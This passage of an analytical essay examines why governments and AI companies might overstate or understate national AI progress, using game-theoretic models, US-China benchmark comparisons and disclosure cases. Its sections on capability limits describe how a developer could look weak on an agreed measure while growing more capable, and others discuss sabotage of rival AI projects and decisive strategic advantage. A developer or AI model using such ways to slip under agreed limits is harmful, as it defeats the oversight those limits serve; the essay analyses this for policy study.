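The motives involving allies, investment and export controls are inferred from what each audience would want to know, and they have less support than the others. The export control motive is especially uncertain, because a government that learns its controls have not held a rival back might either drop them or tighten them.

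### Unknown, private and public capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled two states racing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has some research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The rest is its performance in the race. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance that nothing goes wrong when it uses the technology. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them.

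The results depend on what the states know:

- If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. They are fairly cautious because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help.
- If each state knows only its own capability, the more capable states are safer because they expect to win anyway.
- If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap. States that are close together cut corners to get ahead, while a leader with a wide lead can afford to be careful.

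The effect is clearest in a fully decisive race, where the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 1. If capabilities are private, the leader's safety is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, whatever its rival's capability. If they are public, its safety is the gap between the two states' capabilities divided by 0.9, capped at 1.

| Rival's capability | Gap | Risk of disaster if capabilities are private | Risk of disaster if they are public |
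|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% | 0% |

If capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.7, the average risk is 6% when they are unknown to everyone, 40% when they are private, so that each state knows only its own, and 44% when they are public. In less decisive races, where luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and public capabilities become safer than private ones. Unknown capabilities are never riskier than private ones.

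The states in this model don't choose what to reveal, but their payoffs suggest what they would prefer. The leader in the table always wins, so its payoff equals its level of safety. Against a rival at 0.9, it gets 0.53 if capabilities are private and only 0.11 if they are public. Against a rival at 0.1, making them public raises its payoff from 0.53 to 1. The leader would prefer openness if the gap were wider than about 0.47 and secrecy if it were narrower. The rival would have the same preference, because a disaster hurts it too. But neither can see the gap while capabilities are private, so the leader has to guess whether openness would make the race safer or more dangerous.

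Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were only slightly behind, and they sped up their own programme and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa also had a capable programme, but it built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and never tested one publicly, so it did not set off a race. Most states that are publicly far behind in nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of competing. In the fourth case, Khrushchev claimed a large missile lead without proof, and his bluff provoked an American build-up.

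The cases fit the model, but they don't test it well. States that stay out of the nuclear race also get help with civilian technology and avoid punishment, which could explain their choice even if the gap played no role. The United States could afford to outbuild the Soviet Union, so proof of Soviet missiles might have made it build even faster.

### When a safety warning reveals progress

An AI developer can reveal its progress without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. Publishing the evidence lets others protect themselves. But more advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival laboratory may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its research.

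In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The head of its competitor OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, the rival can verify the danger, so it only has to guess how advanced the laboratory is.

Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it believes there is at least a 50% chance that it faces an advanced one. The rival's speeding up costs an advanced laboratory 2 and any other laboratory 1, because the advanced one has a more valuable lead to lose. Reporting has a separate cost, which varies by laboratory and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5. Each laboratory that reports gets a reward, which includes its benefit from preventing an accident and any outside payment.

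| | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 10% | 20% |
| Other laboratories that report | 15% | 30% |
| Rival's belief that a laboratory that reports is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 25% | 50% |

A laboratory reports if the reward is greater than its reporting cost plus its expected loss from the rival speeding up. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, so with a reward of 1 it reports if its reporting cost is below 0.5. One in ten advanced laboratories has a cost that low.

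Doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings, from 12 to 24 for every 100 laboratories with evidence. But the rival now speeds up after 12 of these warnings instead of 3. If it still sped up only a quarter of the time, the larger reward would attract enough advanced laboratories to raise its belief that a reporting laboratory is advanced to 56%, and it would then want to speed up after every warning. If it did that, no advanced laboratory would report, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. The two sides settle at a belief of 50%, where the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

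Ding writes q for the share of laboratories with evidence that are advanced, u for the rival's threshold, and K_H and K_L for the losses of advanced and other laboratories. The chance that the rival speeds up is the reward divided by b†, up to a maximum of 1, where:

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

In the example, b† is 4. (With a reward of 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody reports, because the rival would take any warning as proof of an advanced laboratory. Ding gives a technical argument for setting it aside.)

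A regulator who checked only whether published warnings came from more advanced laboratories than before would see no change, even though the race had sped up. The rival's haste raises the risk of an accident. If a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt itself, its willingness to report shows that the warning does more good than harm, but if outsiders also pay it to report, its willingness no longer guarantees this.

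A confidential channel to those who can fix a problem leads more laboratories to report it. Suppose public warnings bring a reward of 2 and confidential ones, which reach fewer people, bring 1.8. The rival then speeds up after only 10% of public warnings, and 36% of advanced laboratories and 38% of the others report.

Ding's conclusions reverse if the laboratory's lead is too large for the rival to close, because news of progress would discourage the rival. An advanced laboratory would then have more reason to publish, as a leader that is far ahead does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

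Some evidence suggests that companies react to news of each other's progress and try to limit what rivals learn about their own. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Anthropic let the evaluation group METR inside the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic hid its own methods more than its overall progress.

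### From firms to states

A government that warns of a dangerous AI capability also has two audiences, and the most advanced states may again have the most to lose by speaking. Rivals therefore can't take a government's silence as proof that it has found nothing. Here too, a government can use a confidential channel to warn its allies or the owners of vulnerable systems.

Ding's model is harder to apply to states for three reasons. Laboratories in the model can stay silent but cannot lie, whereas a government can announce a danger that no outsider can check. A state can also respond to a rival's progress with sabotage or export controls, not just faster research, so news of an unbeatable lead might provoke a state where it would discourage a company. And a government may want its rival to hear a warning of danger, for instance in the hope that both will slow down. The model is therefore better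 evidence about when a state would withhold a real finding than about when it would make a false claim.

### The threat of sabotage

The strongest reason to understate progress may be to avoid an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). If the rival controlled the AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first. They could start with spying and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The authors think the threat of sabotage already deters bids for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war, and they call this deterrence "Mutual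 Assured AI Malfunction".

In their account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk. This gives the state an obvious reason to make the project look smaller, slower or more harmless than it is. But it has the opposite incentive when it talks about its ability to sabotage others, because that threat deters rivals only if they believe it. It might therefore understate its progress towards superintelligence and exaggerate its skill at cyberattacks. Proving that skill could make it useless, as with the clandestine capabilities that Green and Long studied.

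In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American counterparts. Progress may also come too suddenly for a rival to respond, or be spread over too many laboratories to follow. And spies who can monitor a project can also steal from it, so the other side has reason to resist them. Arnold concludes that it would be rational for China, for example, to spread false information understating its progress, although this would make deterrence less stable.

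Arnold's article is from 2025, but the companies still describe the problem in similar terms. Anthropic admits at the start of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories.

Whether poor visibility makes hiding worthwhile depends on how suspicious the rival is. Suppose one project in four is a bid for dominance. The rival's spies flag 70% of these projects and 20% of harmless ones. If states hide the dangerous projects, the spies flag only 30% of them.

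| Rival's belief that a project is dangerous | If dangerous projects don't hide | If they all hide |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | 54% | 33% |
| With no alarm | 11% | 23% |

A rival that attacks when it thinks a project is more than 40% likely to be dangerous will attack after an alarm if dangerous projects don't hide. It will never attack if they do, so hiding works perfectly. But a rival with a 20% threshold will spare projects that raise no alarm only if it thinks that dangerous ones don't hide. If it expects them to hide, it will attack every project, including the harmless ones. Arnold argues that a state might see failing to notice a rival's breakthrough as a threat to its existence, which would make its threshold low. If so, secrecy protects a state only while its rival underestimates how much that state is hiding.

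The threat of sabotage would give a state with a harmless project good reason to prove it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this threat will persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm that a project follows the rules without revealing its secrets. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet and may come too late.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is less worried about visibility. He thinks China could probably follow American progress because American security is weak, and an AI breakthrough would probably unfold over months or years. But he estimates only about a 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage will delay American AI by six months or more, partly because China may fear retaliation. He notes that if the United States did expect effective sabotage, its best policy might be not to race visibly, which leaves open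 the possibility of racing in secret.

Delaney also argues that China would be in little danger unless its AI fell well behind America's. A leading state that wants to avoid sabotage should therefore look only slightly ahead. This conflicts with the advice for avoiding a dangerous race, because a rival is most likely to cut corners when it is close behind. The leading state may have to choose between making its rival hurry and making it desperate enough to attack.

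### Partial transparency

Being open about whether development has stopped is different from being open about how far it has got. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why this is hard to arrange. In its model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous the longer they continue. Each can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. Each also fears that its rival is the kind that will never stop.

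Two firms can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes an agreed stop harder, because a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. It makes stopping first easier, because a rival that is willing to follow will do so sooner.

Faster news from better monitoring can raise the risk of disaster before further improvements lower it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms may again avoid disaster.

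Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. If it does, a moderately fast monitoring scheme could be worse than a slow one. The range of delays for which this happens depends on how much the two sides trust each other, which is harder to measure than the monitoring delay.

### Limits that reward looking weak

An agreed limit on capability would reward understatement more directly, because a developer above the limit would have to stop unless it appeared to be below it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require companies to have safeguards in place before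 each step up in capability.

According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Pretraining loss is a closely related measure.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but he finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it to solve problems. Second, developers can shift the figure by changing how they train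 a model or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Judging by the figures in that summary, a developer could make a model considerably more capable without breaking such a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set at 0.90 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o1.

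A developer could thus look weak without lying, by improving in ways the agreed measure does not capture. An outsider would also struggle to catch a false figure, because each company measures loss with its own code and, as oaoage notes, only the trends are comparable. Using several measures, as Kaplan proposes, would make it harder to look weak on all of them.

Pachocki's version of the proposal also creates a reason to exaggerate. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough, so a company that wanted to cross one would gain by overstating its progress on safety. Both temptations would be weak for a company well below the limit and strongest for one about to reach it. A government that wanted its own companies to stay ahead might share these temptations, and would then have little reason to check the companies' figures closely.

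## What have governments and companies claimed about national AI progress?

Governments seldom say in detail how advanced their country's AI is. In 2025 and 2026, most public claims about the AI gap between the United States and China came from companies with something to sell or officials and legislators defending a policy. Few were plainly false. More often, speakers chose a true figure that suited their argument, and listeners took it to mean more than it did.

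### How far China's released models trail

The best check on such claims is to test the models. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs to evaluate leading Chinese models. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index.

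These estimates all measure how much earlier an American model reached the level of a newer rival. For example, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), when that Chinese model was released in June 2026, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been in December 2025, so it was six months behind. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

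| When | Measured by | Models | Months behind the best public American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | All Chinese models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, led by Chinese ones | 4 on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
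| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the company Moonshot | 3 |

The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed, but estimates for spring 2026 alone range from four to eight months. One reason is that progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 330 in May, the next scores 350 in September, and a Chinese model scores 337 in November. Counting from the first American model that did at least as well gives a lag of two months, while counting from the last one that did worse gives six. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that fitting a smooth line through the scores reduces this problem. In this example, the line would give a lag of about four and a half months. Raschka counts from the first model that did at least as well, which tends to make the lag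 look short.

Claims about the gap also mean little without a date, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

The choice of test matters even more. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a test of translating software into another programming language, they scored 42% and 80% respectively. A speaker could honestly cite the science questions to show that China had almost caught up, or the programming test to show that it was far behind.

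### Making one's own side look stronger

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written. Z.ai had a reason to impress investors, because it had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money.

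Z.ai's claim probably overstated how good the model was in general without misreporting any score. The claim was about "standard coding benchmarks", which are public, and questions from public tests often end up in a model's training data. A model can then score better on them than on problems it has never seen. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores, in science and mathematics.

CAISI has an interest too, since it is part of an agency that aims to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Outsiders can't repeat its programming test, because CAISI keeps the questions private. But they can download GLM-5.2 and run the public tests, so they could easily challenge a very unfair result on those. CAISI has also credited Chinese developers. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and in November 2025 it described Moonshot's Kimi K2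 Thinking as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry.

Moonshot made a vaguer claim about a later model, Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company said in July that the model's performance was approaching that of Anthropic's Fable. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the best public closed models at its launch, which is consistent with a term as loose as "approaching".

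Chinese state media have also reported that the gap is closing, mostly by quoting others. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, puts the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March, so the two series measure different things.

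Percentages can also make a lag look smaller than it is. In Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, open-weight models were 8 points behind on an index where GPT-5.5 scores 158. That gap is about 5%, but it took four months to close.

*China Daily* also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and is now two to three months behind. His estimate of the current gap is close to Raschka's. His estimate of the earlier gap is harder to support if he meant 2023 and 2024, because the largest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. Starting from a larger gap makes China's progress look more dramatic than it does in the tests.

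But the newspaper also reported the former president of a Chinese government research academy and another Tsinghua professor as saying that China was weak in difficult reasoning, original innovation and high-end chips. This suggests that the newspaper wasn't only trying to impress foreign readers.

### Making one's own side look weaker

On 10 June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. He said that a single Huawei chip was still a generation behind American ones, but that Huawei could make up for this by linking many chips together. The paper put the interview on its front page while Chinese and American officials were holding trade talks in London that included export controls.

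Ren's remark looks more like a fair description than an attempt to feign weakness. He did have a reason to sound modest, because a month earlier the US Commerce Department had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. But he also told readers that they need not worry about chips, which a company trying to look weak would be unlikely to say. Jensen Huang, the head of Huawei's main competitor, the American chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him, telling CNBC in the same week that Nvidia's technology was a generation ahead of Huawei's.

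The dispute over DeepSeek is harder to classify because reporting low costs makes a company look both poorer and more skilful. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken 2.788 million processor hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with earlier American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

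Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied in an essay that month that DeepSeek's total spending was probably not very different from that of American laboratories, citing reports that it had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on selling such chips to China, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his point about what the $5.6 million covered matches DeepSeek's own paper.

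The dispute over which chips DeepSeek had was more serious. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100, which American companies could not legally sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither gave evidence that outsiders could check, and both had a stake in the export controls, which the official's government enforced and Nvidia wanted loosened. If the official was right, DeepSeek had a legal reason to understate its resources, whether or not it also wanted to help China look weak.

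### Talking a rival up or down

On 28 May 2025, Huang told Bloomberg Television that Huawei's technology was probably comparable to Nvidia's H200. Two weeks later, he said that Nvidia was a generation ahead. Both statements could be true, because the H200 belonged to the generation before Nvidia's newest chips.

Huang's emphasis had changed, and both versions were useful to him. In April, the US government had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. The H20 was much weaker than the H200. If Huawei could already match the H200, banning the H20 would do little except give Huawei the market. That supported Huang's case against the export controls, which he had publicly called a failure a week before the Bloomberg interview. Saying that Nvidia was ahead was more useful with customers choosing between the two companies.

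In November 2025, he told the *Financial Times* that China was "going to win the AI race", then said in a statement the same day that it was "nanoseconds behind". He may well have believed all of this. Most of these statements are predictions or figures of speech, so no test could show that he exaggerated.

American officials described China's models as close behind and its chip production as small. In June 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the gap in that period. Two days after Ren's interview, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The low figure made his department's controls look effective, but he warned Congress not to take comfort from it.

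That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's limit. Production may have grown faster than he expected, or the two figures may have been counted differently, since each chip combines two processors and Huawei was also using up a stock of processors made in Taiwan. Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders can't tell which estimate was closer. Even if Kessler's was wrong, that would not prove he deliberately understated Huawei's output.

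A congressional report in November 2026 both belittled China's AI progress and warned of its danger. The Republican chairmen of two House of Representatives committees published the report after an investigation that began in April, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). One of the report's findings, in the copy held by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities "extracted from American models".

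The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. This shows that extraction happens, but not how much of China's progress comes from it. Measuring that would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without any answers from American models, which only its developer could easily do.

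The charge is plausible, because Chinese companies have stayed only months behind their American competitors on far smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Distillation may help make up for the difference in spending, but so may talented researchers, more efficient methods and published research.

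The committees also want the United States to build its own cheap open-weight models and to punish extraction. Describing China's progress as stolen helps justify the punishment, and describing it as dangerous helps justify acting soon. Both can be true, since a copied capability works as well as an original one. But if Chinese developers really depended on American models, they would find it easier to follow the United States closely than to overtake it.

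The chairmen write that China can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cyber. They cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That would mean a lag of about five months. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

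The September finding also implies that Z.ai improved very quickly. In CAISI's July test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. The developer may have used an easier test, or Z.ai may have improved that much in three months. The developer competes with Z.ai and stood to gain from restrictions on Chinese models, though this alone is no reason to think its result was wrong.

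### The Chinese charge that Washington hypes a threat

*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. This range includes every estimate in the table except Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months. The think tank described military, cyber and biological risks from Chinese AI and recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

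A Chinese journal translated the report in September, and the Chinese business site Huxiu republished it as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In its introduction, the journal describes the report's "security threats" as a way to lobby the American state into suppressing China, and warns readers that the report does not represent objective fact. But it also calls China one of the world's leaders in AI, and Huxiu's headline presents the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts.

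So the journal objects to Americans treating a technology meant for economic development as a threat, but it does not really accuse the think tank of overstating what Chinese models can do. Chinese officials often make a similar complaint, that Washington stretches the idea of national security too far. Ren's accusation was closer to one of threat inflation, or overstating a rival's power, and the party's newspaper printed it on the front page.

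Even a correct estimate of how good Chinese models are would not be enough to determine how threatening they are, because test scores are a poor guide to what an army can do with a model. *Red Lines* judges the models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but adds that their energy use and slow responses have kept China's military from deploying them widely.

American estimates have not been nearly as wrong as those behind the missile gap, at least for released models. They differ by only a few months, and anyone can check them by downloading and testing most of China's leading AI models.

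### Why released models can't reveal what developers hold back

Exaggeration about a released model is easier to expose than concealment of a better one. If a company overstates what a released model can do, the model may fall short when outsiders test it, as GLM-5.2 did. But if the company keeps a better model private, outsiders cannot test it, and public results will be consistent with the released model being its best. Tests of a released model therefore show only the minimum that its developer can do. Exaggerated claims about an unreleased model are as hard to check as a denial that one exists.

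Public comparisons can also misjudge the gap without anyone's intending it, because companies take different amounts of time to release what they build. The real gap between two countries is:

real gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose the public gap is three months. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is six months. If the delays are reversed, there is no gap. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

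These delays have become longer and less predictable for frontier models. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April 2026. According to The Straits Times, the US government abruptly withdrew the Fable and Mythos models in June. CAISI could still include Mythos Preview in its July tests, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The American government could therefore see more of its own companies' progress than the public, but it has no such access to unreleased Chinese models. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, which would make China's progress harder to measure as well.

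None of this shows that either country is feigning weakness. A company may delay releasing a model to test its safety, to save scarce computing power or to stop competitors from copying it. Showing feigned weakness would require evidence of intent, such as an instruction to make a model score worse than it could, or a public denial that internal records contradict.

### Announcing a capability and withholding the method

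On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said that they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They also said that they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so the announcement partly reflects the government's choices.

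The announcement was a claim of strength that the public could not test, much like the American disclosures about stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The companies gave defensive reasons for it. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that they want organisations to move quickly to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. They said they withheld the methods to keep them from attackers. The companies would have had these ordinary security reasons even with no foreign rival.

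But the statement also showed rivals that unreleased American models could do something remarkable. It hinted at where to look, because the companies explained that the newer standards rest on different mathematics. They added that American laboratories "are not the only research labs", implying that others might make the same discoveries.

Outsiders had to judge the claim by the behavior of those who had seen the evidence. Three days earlier, three US federal bodies had announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The companies also moved up the replacement of their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Moving it up is expensive, and a company that had found nothing would have less reason to do it.

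It is less clear how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two government notices from 2 December. The three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, in a notice it issued alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the main danger is to secrets that have to last for years, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Investors also had to guess, because the companies neither listed the kind of mathematics Bitcoin depends on as affected nor ruled it out. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% after the statement, then fell back the same afternoon.

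Raschka compared released models, partly because of the news about cryptography, so his three-month gap doesn't measure how far ahead the unreleased American models are. The dates of the discoveries would show how long the companies have had models this capable, but the companies are withholding those dates and do not explain why.

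## Can a reputation for honesty restrain claims about AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason not to invent a warning about AI, because they will want people to believe their next one. A government has the same reason to be careful in what it says about its country's AI. Models such as Sartori's suggest that this concern restrains speakers when they expect to deal with the same listeners again, those listeners soon discover their lies, someone can hold them to account, and they gain more from being believed later than from lying now. Those models are about threats to fight, so applying them to AI is an inference.

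### Repeated dealings and early discovery

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

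These dealings are documented, but their effect on honesty is a guess. A government that sent a false alarm, or hid an incident that later became public, could expect the other side to doubt its next warning. This gives it a reason to be truthful about accidents, but a weaker one to be truthful about how advanced its systems are, especially since a warning can itself reveal progress.

How soon a lie comes to light depends mostly on whether the system is public. Outsiders can test a released model within days, but for an unreleased one they rely on what the developer shows them. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and gave everyone else a 244-page account of it. The partners could have noticed if Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, but not if it had kept back a better model.

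Delay weakens the penalty for lying. Suppose a state would gain 1 unit from a lie today, would lose 3 units if caught, and weights each year four-fifths as much as the year before. With a 90% chance of getting caught after three months, its expected loss is about 2.6 units, which outweighs the gain. With a 40% chance of getting caught after three years, the expected loss is only about 0.6 units, so the state benefits from lying.

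### Who pays for a false claim

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) compare a reputation for honesty that belongs to a country with one that belongs to its leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have an incentive to remove a leader caught bluffing. Guisinger and Smith find that diplomacy works better when leaders have to answer to their citizens.

This probably doesn't carry over to AI. Voters can see a leader back down from a threat, but they can't see that a secret system is worse than the leader said. They also have little obvious reason to punish a leader for hiding the country's strength from a rival. And companies make many of the claims about AI, so a government can disown one that turns out to be false.

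Companies also have reputations to protect, but this does not always make them keep their word. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when it will release its most advanced models. In the third version, the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. If one company's reversal damages the credibility of all of them, each has less reason to protect its own. Anthropic changed its policy openly, however, so the case is evidence about broken promises rather than false claims of progress.

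### Feigning restraint until the lead is decisive

Even a speaker that is sure to be found out will lie if it gains enough by lying. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case, in which the United States might build AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against every rival indefinitely. Such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival that feared for its survival might still attack to prevent it. The United States would therefore want to promise never to use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling" them.

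But an aggressive state would make the same promise. It could feign restraint until it had the advantage, then break the promise.

In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It makes a promise and would lose *m* by breaking it. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains the advantage, and an aggressive state can break its promise by using that advantage, for a net gain of *V* minus *m*. The promise therefore restrains an aggressive state only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If dominance is worth 100 and a ruined reputation subtracts 5, an aggressive state gains 95 by breaking its promise.

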